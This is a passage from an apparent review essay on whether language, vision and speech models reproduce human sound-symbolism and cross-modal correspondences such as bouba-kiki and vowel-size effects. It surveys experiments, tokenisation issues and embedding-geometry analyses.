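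The effect also seems to exist without language. Four-month-old infants looked longer when "kiki" was paired with a rounded shape or "bubu" with an angular one. In the experiments on pitch and height, however, infants looked longer at pairs that matched, so this result needs careful interpretation. The evidence from animals is harder to dismiss. In 2026, researchers at the University of Padua found the effect in one- and three-day-old chicks, and researchers at the University of Parma found it in adult dogs.

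Chicks show the effect even though they have no lips to round, so the feel of saying "bouba" can't be its only source. Hearing may not be the only source either. Gexin Zhao's *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* cites research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people were sensitive to sound symbolism but lost this sensitivity when researchers restrained their mouths. Text-only models lack both hearing and the physical experience of speaking.

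### What reaches a text-only model

A text-only model receives tokens rather than letters. Most developers split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, such as *t* and *h*, and joins the two into a new token. It repeats this step tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, and invented words are split into smaller tokens that the method has already produced.

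The model receives each token as an ID number. If the tokenizer splits "brev" into "bre" and "v", and "brov" into "bro" and "v", the numbers for "bre" and "bro" don't show that they share two letters. The model has to learn which letters each token contains from text in which people spell words out, make typing errors or put words in alphabetical order. It can learn what the letters sound like only after it has learned this.

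*Iconicity in Large Language Models* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of text that could help a model learn about sound, including children's books, poetry, literary criticism and academic writing about sound symbolism. Rhymes show that "though" sounds like "go" and not like "rough". Dictionaries also give pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has one symbol for each speech sound. One research tool has extracted 1.6 million transcribed words from the online dictionary Wiktionary.

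However, a model may not need any information about sound. If words for spiky things tend to contain *k*, it can learn to associate the letter directly with spikiness. How well this works depends on how strongly real vocabularies link sounds with meanings.

### Large and small words in 27 languages

In *Adversarially Probing Cross-Family Sound Symbolism in 27 Languages*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sounds in a word indicate the size it describes. They collected 15 adjectives meaning "small" and 15 meaning "large" from each language, transcribed them by sound, and trained simple programs to tell the two groups apart. They tested each program on a language it had not been trained on. The vowel in "see" consistently predicted that a word meant "small", and *o* predicted that it meant "large".

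Related languages inherit similar words, so a program could do well just by matching words to those of a related language. When Sharma and colleagues trained one type of program only on the languages least similar to the test language, it still got 55.8 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent.

They also tried to remove the information about relatedness. A small neural network turned each word into 64 numbers. One classifier used these to guess the word's size, and another used them to guess whether its language was very similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar to the test language. Training adjusted the 64 numbers to minimise

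*L*(size) − λ *L*(similarity),

where each *L* is a classifier's error and λ rises from 0 to 1. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the similarity classifier does worse, so training strips out the clues that this classifier could use.

The method worked as intended. Accuracy on similarity fell from 54.4 per cent to 34.0, about the level of guessing among three options, while accuracy on size fell only from 55.4 to 54.4. But the size signal is weak, since 54.4 per cent of 30 adjectives per language is about 16 correct answers, and guessing would give 15. Three broad levels of similarity are also a crude measure of ancestry, and Sharma and colleagues are cautious about calling the pattern universal.

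The English words "big" and "small" go against the usual pattern, since people usually find the vowel in "big" small and the vowel in "small" large. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that some of the patterns in English size adjectives don't extend to other parts of speech. For shape, Zhao cites a 2021 study by Sidhu and colleagues that found the maluma-takete pattern in English nouns. A language model learns from far more words than these 810 adjectives and could combine many weak patterns, but vocabulary alone doesn't seem to offer much evidence of these correspondences.

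The model could also combine these patterns with what it has read about objects. Even in people, the match between vowels and size seems to involve knowledge about objects. Hoshi, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Associations Dominate Over Perceptual Associations in Vowel–Size Iconicity*, asked 69 people in Japan and Germany to sort spoken nonsense words, such as "tokopu" and "kipite", and pictures of animals. The pictures of large animals were smaller than those of small animals. People's performance depended mainly on the real animal's size, and the picture's size had only a marginal influence. A model can learn the sizes of real animals from text, since even word embeddings reflect which animals are large.

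### A profile for each letter

Zhao tested what each letter of the English alphabet suggests, using 4,420 pairs of invented words that differed in a single letter, such as "brev" and "brov". The pairs covered all 210 consonant contrasts and all 10 vowel contrasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated each word from 0 to 100 on nine scales: size, shape (from round to spiky), brightness, texture, speed, temperature, pleasantness, weight and elevation.

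Zhao measured each contrast by Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two words' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The average *d*, ignoring sign, was 0.59, which researchers usually call a medium effect. All but two of the 220 contrasts reliably changed the ratings on at least one scale. Words with *i* were rated small, bright, fast and light, and words with *o* were rated large, dark and heavy. The differences were larger when the letter occurred twice in a word.

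Zhao then tested whether people agreed with the models. Ninety-three native English speakers saw 54 of the pairs and answered questions such as "Which feels spikier?" They chose the word that the models predicted 85.3 per cent of the time. This figure overstates general agreement, because Zhao had picked pairs on which the models showed large and consistent effects. A second experiment, with 688 people, used randomly drawn pairs from all 220 contrasts, and agreement fell to 65.7 per cent. Even this may be an overstatement, because Zhao tested each contrast only on the scale where the models' ratings differed most.

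| Scale | Contrasts tested | Choices that agreed with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 23 | 76.4% |
| Pleasantness | 33 | 71.5% |
| Weight | 33 | 67.6% |
| Texture | 31 | 66.9% |
| Speed | 33 | 65.4% |
| Brightness | 21 | 58.8% |
| Size | 17 | 57.8% |
| Elevation | 27 | 57.5% |
| Temperature | 2 | 53.7% |

Shape, the subject of the bouba-kiki effect, ranks first. Brightness, size and elevation, the three properties people most often match with pitch, rank near the bottom. This may be because the models are worse at predicting them or because people agree less about them.

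The scales also overlap a lot. Across the 26 letters, the models' scores for size and weight correlated at .95, and those for brightness and elevation at .85. Pleasantness correlated at −.95 with roughness and −.65 with weight. The models may have been using only a few broad qualities, such as large and heavy or smooth and pleasant, instead of nine separate ones. Zhao points out that these properties also go together in people's correspondences and in the physical world.

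The link between brightness and elevation is interesting because people match both with high pitch. Vowels such as *i* also scored higher on elevation than vowels such as *a*, but phoneticians call *i* a "high" vowel because the tongue is high in the mouth. A model trained on text about phonetics could rate words with *i* as high because of this label alone, which is another case of the shared-word problem.

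### Sound or spelling?

Zhao tested whether people were responding to sound by playing the words to native speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic, who never saw them written. On 30 selected pairs, 155 listeners typically chose the predicted word 76.7 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, 452 listeners did so 68.4 per cent of the time on 40 other randomly drawn contrasts. All five groups did better than chance, and how well the non-native speakers knew English made no difference.

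The second experiment tests the models less directly than it seems to. For half the contrasts, Zhao reused pairs on which at least 75 per cent of readers had already agreed. For the other half, Zhao wrote new questions and predicted the answers without using the models. But when the models answered the same questions, their choices closely matched the listeners' across both experiments (a correlation of .89). The models' ratings of spelling therefore captured much of what people hear.

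Zhao suggests that people learn these associations by producing sounds, and tests whether features of pronunciation, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate and whether air keeps flowing, can predict the models' ratings of consonants. The predictions correlated with the ratings at .87 when the calculation left out one pair of letters at a time. When it left out every pair containing a particular letter, the correlation fell to .49. These predictions usually had the right direction but the wrong size, and were less accurate than guessing the average every time. They were worst for letters with no close counterpart, such as *h*, *r* and *l*.

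So the models' ratings don't follow from a simple rule about how the mouth makes each sound, although 21 consonants may be too few to find a more complicated one. The models may have learned some associations letter by letter.

Some of people's associations also seem to come from spelling. English readers judged *c*, *k* and *q* differently, although all three often stand for the same sound. When people compared two letters and one was among the six rarest in English (*z*, *q*, *j*, *x*, *k* and *v*), they chose the rarer one as spikier 80.8 per cent of the time and as more pleasant only 29.5 per cent of the time. A text-only model can learn which letters are rare without any information about sound. But rarity explains only a small part of the results, since adjusting for it changed people's agreement on each scale by at most 4.6 percentage points.

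The main weakness of this work as evidence about what text can teach is that its three main models process images as well as text. Zhao also ran two models with public weights that take only text as input. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the majority of people on 65.8 per cent of the 440 pairs in the larger reading experiment and OLMo 2 13B on 56.1 per cent, compared with 72.3 to 78.9 per cent for the three main models.

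Llama's result suggests that text carries some of these associations. We can't conclude much from OLMo's ratings, because the results from one half of its word pairs were almost unrelated to those from the other half. The gap between these two models and the main three could be due to training on images and audio, but the main three could also be more capable overall.

### Real words behind invented ones

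Before Zhao's work, Marklová and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 could invent words whose sound suggested their meaning. They told it to act as an expert on the language of a fictional South American tribe. For each of 68 meanings, they had it describe a fitting sound and then make up a word. For "movement", it produced "looana" and wrote that "loo" suggested sustained motion.

The researchers then showed 672 Czech and German speakers two meanings and two of GPT-4's invented words at a time and asked them to match each word to a meaning. They were right 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the group and the set of words. The invented words were easier to guess than real words from distant languages. In an earlier experiment with almost the same meanings, Czech speakers had scored 57 to 61 per cent with words from Turkish, Japanese and Hindi.

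GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored people on the same task, with 75 to 82 per cent. GPT-4 had invented the words and could have recognised its own patterns, but Claude, which hadn't invented them, scored slightly higher. However, both models relied heavily on word length, the strongest cue measured. They did better when the longer invented word went with the longer Czech or German one. Resemblance to the Czech or German word usually helped too. A model can use either cue without linking a sound to a quality such as softness.

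Real words have a more obvious influence on judgements of emotion. In *Do LLMs Agree with Humans on Emotional Associations to Nonsense Words?*, Miyakawa, Matsuhira and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 four invented words at a time and asked which it associated most and least with an emotion such as joy or disgust. A word's score was the share of its appearances in which GPT-4 chose it as "most" minus the share in which GPT-4 chose it as "least". On average across six emotions, GPT-4's scores for 272 words correlated at .40 with those of native English speakers, while scores from two halves of the human sample correlated at .69.

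GPT-4's explanations of its choices often mentioned similar real words, linking "juy" with "joy", "voathe" with "loathe" and "roice" with "rejoice". A model's explanation isn't always a reliable account of how it reached its answer, but these resemblances are clear. Miyakawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed with people most closely about disgust because English has many disgust-related words for the invented ones to resemble. The explanations also described "roice" as sounding soft, so GPT-4 may have used sound symbolism as well.

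People also judge invented words by the real words they resemble, so a model that does this may still be imitating them. But it makes a single invented word poor evidence of sound symbolism. Zhao's design is better because it tests the same two letters in about 20 pairs of words, so a chance resemblance to "joy" or "loathe" would affect only one or two pairs. The models' ratings for a contrast were fairly consistent between one half of the pairs and the other.

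GPT-4 also learned from images, so these results can't show what a model learns from text alone.

### Vowels and size in a text-only model

Kowalczyk's bachelor's thesis, *Magnitude symbolism without sound* (2026), provides a more direct test. Kowalczyk gave three models 40 invented words, such as "ibib", from an earlier experiment with speakers of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Each word supposedly described the size of a jewel, and the model had to rate that size from 1 (very small) to 4 (very large). One of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, is text-only.

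Kowalczyk recorded the probability the model gave each number and averaged the numbers, weighting each by its probability. If the model gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to the numbers 1 to 4, the word's score would be 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.7. This method can pick up a slight leaning that the model's single most likely answer would hide.

People in the earlier experiment generally judged words to be larger if they contained voiced consonants (such as *b*, *d* and *g*) instead of voiceless ones (*p*, *t* and *k*), vowels made at the back of the mouth, or vowels made with the tongue low, such as *a*. DeepSeek reliably reproduced the effect of voicing. It rated words with low vowels as larger than words with high ones only when it had to choose between "small" and "large", and it showed no reliable effect of back vowels.

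Spelling affected the results. Kowalczyk presented the words in ordinary letters, in IPA, and in IPA with spaces between the symbols, which makes the model process each sound separately. DeepSeek showed no statistically significant effects with ordinary spelling, but when it chose between two sizes, voicing had a significant effect in both IPA formats.

Kowalczyk takes this as evidence against memorisation, since an IPA transcription of an invented word is unlikely to appear in the training text. I don't find this convincing, because IPA marks the question as one about phonetics, and phoneticians have written since the 1920s that *i* sounds small. A model could have learned that rule from their writing and applied it to a new word. The thesis also tested many combinations of model, format and scale, so a few of the weaker effects may be due to chance.

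The two other models process images as well as text. GPT-4o-mini gave ratings closest to people's, while Qwen3.5-9B reversed the usual pattern and rated words with low vowels as smaller. DeepSeek's results are therefore modest evidence that a model can learn some sound symbolism from text, but not that it would apply this knowledge when reading ordinary words.

### Can text models tell what rhymes?

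Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, argue that text-only models miss the look and sound of language altogether. They compare such a model to Mary, the scientist in the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every fact about colour but has never seen any. Their H-Test has ten tasks in which a model must work out a hidden rule to sort words or phrases into two groups. Depending on the task, the items in one group might contain a palindrome, a misplaced capital letter, or words that rhyme.

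The models saw 50 sorted examples before each answer. Guessing would get 50 per cent of the answers right, and people got them all right. Claude 2 did best, with about 60 per cent, while GPT-3.5 averaged 52.3 per cent and LLaMA 2 70B averaged 44.8 per cent. Giving the models more examples made little difference, and asking them to reason step by step usually made their answers worse. Training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 further examples of each task didn't help.

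These failures are striking, but only the rhyming task is about sound. The others depend on letters, words and punctuation, which are all present in text, so tokenisation is a more likely explanation than a lack of senses. The hidden rules also make the test harder. Lee and Lim did not ask directly whether a sentence starts with a vowel, because a model could work that out from memorised facts, such as that "elephant" starts with *e* and that *e* is a vowel. But spelling could stand in for sound through facts like these.

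Later models did much better. Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 per cent and GPT-4o scored 75.0 per cent. Both were trained on images as well as text, but Lee and Lim couldn't establish that this was the reason, and LLaVA, an open model also trained on images, scored only 54.9 per cent. The improvement may not have extended to sound. Lee and Lim's table lists 94.5 per cent for GPT-4o on rhyme, but its headings seem to be in the wrong order, because they write that GPT-4o achieved near-human results on palindromes and spelled-out mathematics. If so, GPT-4o scored only 56 per cent on rhyme.

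Language models still have trouble with rhyme. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) tested several models on finding rhymes in poems in seven languages. Claude did best among the models in four languages, but a specialised program outperformed them all in every language. The models sometimes imposed a common rhyme scheme on a poem that didn't follow it, and so paired words that don't rhyme. They seem to have relied on how poems are usually structured. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) found similarly uneven results in Greek. Claude 4.5 was the only model to identify one difficult rhyme with misleading spelling, but it misclassified another with every prompt the researchers tried.

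Newer models are much better at basic reading skills. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models on 135 questions about early literacy in Kiswahili, and the best, GPT-5.4, answered 132 correctly. However, Kiswahili spelling follows pronunciation closely, so the letters give a model much more information about sound than they would in English.

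## Whether training on images or audio strengthens the correspondences

If text-only models fall short because they have never seen a shape or heard a word, models trained on images or recordings should match people more closely. Marjieh and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because training on images gave GPT-4 no special advantage on colour. Most of the other evidence concerns the bouba-kiki effect, which researchers can test with an invented word and a picture.

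### Sharp and round words in CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Its developers trained it on captioned images so that each image's vector is close to its caption's vector. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from descriptions, uses a version of CLIP to process the description.

In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested both with 648 invented words. Half combined consonants that people tend to find sharp, such as *k* and *t*, with *e* or *i*, as in "kiteki". The other half combined consonants such as *b* and *m* with *o* or *u*, as in "bodubo". Words in either half could also contain *a*. To get a direction from round to sharp, they subtracted the vectors for ten adjectives such as "plump" from those for ten such as "spiky". They then scored the invented words by semantic projection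 onto this direction.

Given a random pair of one sharp word and one round word, CLIP scores the sharp one higher 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Stable Diffusion generated 50 pictures from each word, and scoring those pictures instead of the words gave 74 per cent.

People matched pictures made from "kiki" and "bouba" to the right name 73 per cent of the time, and pictures made from other invented words 55 per cent. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between questions gave figures of 89 and 78 per cent. The raw 55 per cent is probably a better guide than the adjusted 78 to how visible the effect is in a typical pair.

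The models probably weren't repeating accounts of the experiment. Only 12 of about two billion English captions in the training collection contained both names, and Stable Diffusion produced nothing coherent when prompted to depict the experiment.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor also ran the test on four encoders trained only on text. The table shows how often each model ranked a sharp word above a round one. For the last column, the researchers reversed the method and scored the adjectives along a direction taken from the invented words.

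| Model | Training data | Invented words | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text and images | 77% | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion | Text and images | 74% | 97% |
| SMPNet | Text | 76% | 82% |
| SDRoBERTa | Text | 74% | 71% |
| SMiniLM | Text | 53% | 57% |
| SALBERT | Text | 50% | 54% |

The two larger text-only encoders did as well on the invented words as the models trained on images. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it suggests that training on images added little.

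Training on images may have helped CLIP with the adjectives, but its lead over SMPNet is 16 pairs out of only 100, formed from ten sharp and ten round adjectives. CLIP's text encoder is also about three times the size of SMPNet, and size clearly affects the results among the text-only encoders.

Ranking thousands of real nouns in the same way gives better evidence that images help. Stable Diffusion put "butterball" and "yolk" near the round end and "shard" and "hexagon" near the sharp end. SMPNet's round end included "baboon", "mongoose" and "moo", which are more like the invented words than like words for round things. But CLIP made similar mistakes, with "lord" and "goddaughter" at its round end.

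### Starting from a picture

The CLIP test used no pictures, since both the invented words and the adjectives went through the text encoder. *What does Kiki look like?* (Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven, 2024) did use pictures, as experiments with people usually do. Some of its 17 pairs of curved and jagged shapes came from earlier human experiments, and others were made by joining random points with curves or straight lines. Four models then had to choose the best label for each shape from 36 syllables such as "loo" and "kee".

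CLIP and GPT-4o chose sounds such as *m* and "oo" more often for curved shapes, as people do, but ViLT and BLIP2 did not. CLIP showed no reliable effect when the researchers compared the probabilities of all the syllables instead of only the top choice. When GPT-4o had to build two-syllable names, it produced "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 times for curved ones.

Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) followed this up in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, testing two versions of CLIP with ten prompt wordings. They counted an answer as correct only if the model correctly labelled both the curved and the jagged shape in a pair. CLIP did so about 80 per cent of the time with real adjectives, but was mostly at chance with invented words, including those built using Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method. It tended to choose the same few labels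 whatever the picture showed.

The researchers also used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a model's output. They put a curved and a jagged shape side by side and checked which half contributed more to the match with "bouba" or "kiki". Neither version of CLIP reliably got both names right more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The matches depended mostly on the centres of the shapes or the background, not the edges.

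This result is more convincing for ViT, the newer design, than for ResNet, the older one. ResNet favoured the round shape even when the label was an adjective like "spiky", so its failure with "kiki" is weak evidence about sound symbolism. ViT handled the adjectives well and failed only with the invented words.

### Why the methods disagree

The embedding scores measure whether "kiteki" is closer to "spiky" than "bodubo" is. To pass a forced choice, the model must rank "kiteki" above every other label for a picture, which is much harder if it prefers some words regardless of the picture.

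Suppose a model gives "bodubo" a match score of 0.30 with a curved shape and 0.28 with a jagged one, and gives "kiteki" 0.22 and 0.24. Each word scores higher with the expected shape, but the model chooses "bodubo" for both shapes because it outscores "kiteki" on each. Something like this may have happened with CLIP, which gave "bouba" a high probability whatever the shape.

This can't be the whole explanation. Verhoef and colleagues compared all the probabilities, which would have revealed such shifts, and in CLIP they found only slight ones that were not statistically significant. With 17 pairs of shapes, though, they could have missed a weak effect.

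A more important difference is whether the test requires the model to match something in one sense with something in the other. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that patterns in language alone could have produced the 2023 result, since vocabularies already link some sounds with some meanings. The text-only encoders separated the invented words about as well as CLIP did, which supports this explanation.

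A Japanese replication suggests the same thing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that Iida and Funakura applied the embedding method to Japanese models and did not find the effect, although Japanese speakers had shown the strongest effect of 25 language groups. Japanese has words such as *pocha-pocha* (chubby) and *puyo-puyo* (fat), so *p*, which the recipe treats as sharp, is often associated with roundness. The scores may therefore depend more on a language's vocabulary than on any general link between sound and shape. However, Iida and Funakura also found that the vectors meant to separate sharp from round were too similar, which would have weakened the test in any language.

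Stable Diffusion's pictures show that the association can appear in generated images. But the text encoder may produce most of this effect by giving "bodubo" a vector similar to that of "plump" before image generation starts. Some of the pictures also came from resemblances to real words. For example, "donudo" produced something like a doughnut.

The two studies also used different CLIP models. Alper and Averbuch-Elor's had 340 million parameters in its text encoder alone, while Verhoef and colleagues' had about 151 million in total and was trained on fewer images. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. On balance, the embedding results are decent evidence that these models link spelling with words for shapes, but weak evidence that they link spelling with the shapes themselves.

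### Naming spiky cats and tiny chairs

Loakman, Li and Lin (2024), in *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, replaced abstract shapes with pictures of things, such as a spiky cat and a rounded cat. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and three sizes of the open model LLaVA chose between two names for each picture. The researchers compared the models' answers with the majority choice of ten people.

GPT-4 agreed with people 86 per cent of the time for the names "kiki" and "bouba". Across six less familiar pairs of names, it agreed only 47.8 per cent of the time, and the best model reached 50.4 per cent. GPT-4 had presumably learned about the two famous names but not a rule it could apply to others. For "penape" and "gunogu", its agreement was 29 per cent, so it seems to have had some association with those names that people lacked.

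The models did better with size. The researchers showed them tiny and huge versions of the same things and offered names such as "zil" and "zal". GPT-4's choices matched people's 58.5 per cent of the time, and 76.5 per cent when the prompt first explained that the sound of a word can be related to size. Loakman and colleagues take this to mean that the models understood the relationship but had been relying on other aspects of the pictures. The explanation may instead have prompted GPT-4 to use the textbook finding that *i* sounds small, which would be easy to apply because the two names differed only in their vowels. A similar explanation about shape, where the names differed in most of their letters, barely helped GPT-4 (48.2 per cent).

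People, by contrast, agreed with one another more about shape than about size. Zhao's chatbots also agreed with people more about shape when they rated written words without pictures. GPT-4 may therefore have trouble connecting the word with the picture when judging shape.

More recent chatbots seem better at this. In *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity*, ChatGPT and Gemini matched invented words with abstract images more accurately than people did. People did equally well whether a person or a chatbot had made the pair. The paper suggests that the chatbots draw on the associations of many people and are less affected by personal ones. If that fully explained the result, both chatbots should have beaten people on pairs that people had made, but only Gemini did.

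If a cross-modal correspondence is a match that most people make, an association that ChatGPT can recover from its own drawings but that people mostly miss doesn't qualify. The comparison is also uneven because people drew by hand in a half-hour session, so their images may have expressed the words less clearly. Neither point explains Gemini's success with human-made pairs. But the experiment included no text-only model, so it can't show how much Gemini's training on images contributed to that success.

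### Hearing the words

Models that process speech don't have to rely on spelling. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni on the same words in ordinary spelling, in phonetic notation and as synthetic speech. The models chose which of two opposites, such as "sharp" and "round", suited each word better.

The test's 2,930 invented words are more informative than its 8,052 real words that imitate sounds or sensations, such as "whizz", because a model can answer questions about the real words by knowing what they mean. The researchers derived the expected answers for the invented words from earlier human ratings of different types of speech sound. Averaged over the three formats, the models did better than guessing on 13 of 19 scales.

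With invented words, the models judged size and speed better from audio than from spelling, but spelling worked better for beauty and for sharpness, the property at issue in the bouba-kiki effect.

Phonetic notation sometimes worked better than audio or spelling. The larger Qwen model chose correctly between "sharp" and "round" 73.1 per cent of the time from notation, 58.4 per cent from audio and 53.7 per cent from spelling. As with DeepSeek in Kowalczyk's thesis, the notation may have led the model to apply what linguists have written about each sound.

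The paper also reports a correlation of up to .579 between which scales were easy for the models and which were easy for ten graduate students. This correlation does not measure whether the models and students gave similar answers about particular words.

*Hearing Like Humans?* made a more direct comparison, using recordings of a woman reading 536 invented words. Eight speech models rated how rounded and how pointed each word sounded, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of human listeners. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached a correlation of .47. The highest achievable correlation was about .84, estimated from how well two halves of the human sample agreed. Three of the models showed no reliable correlation.

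The models also seem to have used different features of the sound than people did. People's judgements depended most on spectral tilt, which is how a sound's energy is divided between low and high frequencies. The correlation between differences in words' tilt and differences in their ratings, a measure of second-order similarity, was .43 for people and no higher than .06 for any model.

Four of the models could also process images, and three of these have publicly released weights. When those three had to match a recording of "bouba" or "kiki" with a rounded or pointed shape, their answers depended heavily on factors other than the sound. Gemma4-E4B always picked the shape that came first in the prompt. Qwen3-Omni picked the pointed shape 80 per cent of the time. MiniCPM-o-4.5 was right about two-thirds of the time, but it also favoured the first shape.

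Poor vision doesn't explain these failures, because when the models rated 90 shapes without any sound, their ratings correlated with people's at .94 or more. Qwen3-Omni processes its input in successive layers, and an analysis of these found that it settled on a rating only in the last few. By then it clearly separated round shapes from pointed ones but barely separated round-sounding words from pointed-sounding ones.

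The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in how the models represent speech. But they did not test the models on the same 536 words in writing, so their results can't show whether the models do better or worse with spoken words than with written ones.

### Why exposure to a sense may not be enough

Training on images or audio has not reliably made models' responses more like people's on the bouba-kiki effect. The successes mostly involve famous names, tests that a model could pass using text alone, or recent chatbots whose training differs from that of text-only models in many other ways. A fair test would train two models on the same text and add images or recordings for only one of them.

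The training task probably matters more than which senses are involved. A model that transcribes speech has to treat "kiki" as the same word whoever says it, so tracking qualities such as spectral tilt helps little. CLIP learns to match captions to pictures, and the sound of the words in a caption seldom helps with that. In both cases the data contain information that people use, but the training does little to make the model use it in the same way.

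Developers also often add vision late, by joining a trained image encoder to an existing language model and training only a small part that translates between the two. That part has to learn which objects are in the picture, but may never need to learn that a word's sound fits a shape.

A model may also need to receive images and sound together. Verhoef and colleagues list regularities in how physical objects look and sound among the proposed explanations for the human effect. Someone who rolls a ball or drops a fork sees its shape and hears its noise at the same time. CLIP trains on photographs without sound, so it can't learn such regularities from them. Models trained on video with sound could, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found sound symbolism in audio-visual models. However, that study used embedding scores, so its result may also reflect patterns in words.

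Some of the human mapping may be innate. Sourav and colleagues' results suggest that people need early vision to acquire the bouba-kiki effect, but chicks show it within three days of hatching, when they have seen and heard very little. If evolution supplies part of the mapping, a model could train on any number of images and recordings without acquiring that part, although it might still learn some of it secondhand from text.

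## How matched domains are arranged inside a model

A model's answers can show that it matches two domains, but not how it stores the match. It could do so in at least two ways. It might use a single direction for both domains, so that the step from a low sound to a high one points the same way as the step from dark to bright. Or it might keep sounds and shades far apart but arrange each group in the same pattern.

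### One direction or two similar patterns

Semantic projection, which van Paridon and colleagues used on colour words, can detect a correspondence only if the two domains share a direction. If a model instead stores the correspondence as two matching patterns, a researcher could project "squeak" onto the line from "dark" to "bright", find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't link pitch with brightness.

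In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called matching patterns "second-order isomorphism", the idea behind second-order similarity. As *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* summarises their argument, the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

Suppose a model represents four sounds as "rumble" (0, 0), "hum" (1, 0), "whistle" (4, 0) and "squeak" (6, 0), and four shades as "black" (9, 0), "charcoal" (9, 3), "silver" (9, 8) and "white" (9, 12). The sounds differ only in their first number and the shades only in their second, so the line from "rumble" to "squeak" is at right angles to the line from "black" to "white", and all four sounds would get the same score on the black-to-white line. But if we match the sounds to the shades in the order listed, ranking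 the pairs of sounds by distance gives the same order as ranking the matching pairs of shades.

| Pair of sounds | Distance | Pair of shades | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| rumble, hum | 1 | black, charcoal | 3 |
| whistle, squeak | 2 | silver, white | 4 |
| hum, whistle | 3 | charcoal, silver | 5 |
| rumble, whistle | 4 | black, silver | 8 |
| hum, squeak | 5 | charcoal, white | 9 |
| rumble, squeak | 6 | black, white | 12 |

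Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. To calculate it, the researcher ranks the distances in each group and computes 1 − 6Σ*g*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *g* is the gap between the two ranks in each row and *n* is the number of rows. Here every gap is 0, so the correlation is 1. If the researcher instead paired "rumble" with "silver", "hum" with "black", "whistle" with "white" and "squeak" with "charcoal", the correlation would be −.6.

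However, reversing the order of the shades, so that "rumble" goes with "white" and "squeak" with "black", still gives .89. Second-order similarity is therefore a poor way to tell which ends of two scales go together, which is what a cross-modal correspondence specifies. The spiral of notes that Marjieh and colleagues derived from GPT-3's ratings has the same limitation.

A few known pairs can solve this problem. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a simulation of how children might learn words. The program started with 21 words already matched to images. Given two new words and two new images, it chose the pairing that made the new words' relations to the matched words most similar to the new images' relations to the matched images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and about 90 per cent when it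 started with 83 matched words.

### Water, temperature and three metaphors

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* looked for second-order similarity inside language models. Its first test compared 18 expressions for water, such as "frost", "warm water" and "steam", with temperatures in degrees Celsius. The main model was Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

The researchers first made a vector for each concept. They took 72 prompts and paired each with one response that featured the concept and one that didn't. For example, one prompt asked for a description of a bakery opening in the morning. The response for "snow" described thick flakes drifting to the ground, and the other left out water in every form. The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each set of responses, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1. Subtracting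 removes much of what the responses have in common, such as being about a bakery.

They then calculated "moves". A move is the difference between two concepts' vectors in the same domain, such as "boiling water" minus "icy water". Whatever the two concepts share, such as being water, mostly cancels out. Each move has a counterpart in the other domain, here 100 °C minus 1 °C.

Within each domain, the researchers measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between every pair of moves. The 49 water moves gave 1,176 pairs. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the water distances with the corresponding temperature distances. This comparison did not require a water move and a temperature move to point the same way.

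The correlation was .62. To estimate chance agreement, the researchers shuffled the temperatures among the water words 5,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. The shuffled correlations averaged .31, and 95 per cent of them were below about .41. The average was above zero because two moves that start or end at the same concept resemble each other under any pairing of the domains. Fahrenheit temperatures gave almost the same results.

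Corresponding moves in the water and Celsius domains had an average cosine of only 0.07, an angle of about 86 degrees, so the model had almost no shared direction for "warmer". Neither domain had one clear direction of its own, since the average cosine was 0.16 among the water moves and 0.24 among the Celsius moves.

The researchers also looked for shared features using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. "Boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their 20 strongest features, so a search for shared features would have missed the relationship between the two domains.

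The same method found matching arrangements for three conceptual metaphors. IMPORTANCE IS SIZE had nine pairs of words, such as "tiny" with "negligible". ARGUMENT IS WAR had 11 pairs, such as "attack" with "criticise", and IDEAS ARE FOOD had 12, such as "digest" with "comprehend". The responses used each word literally, with no phrases like "attack her argument" or "a half-baked idea". This kept shared words out of the test, but the model's training data certainly included such phrases.

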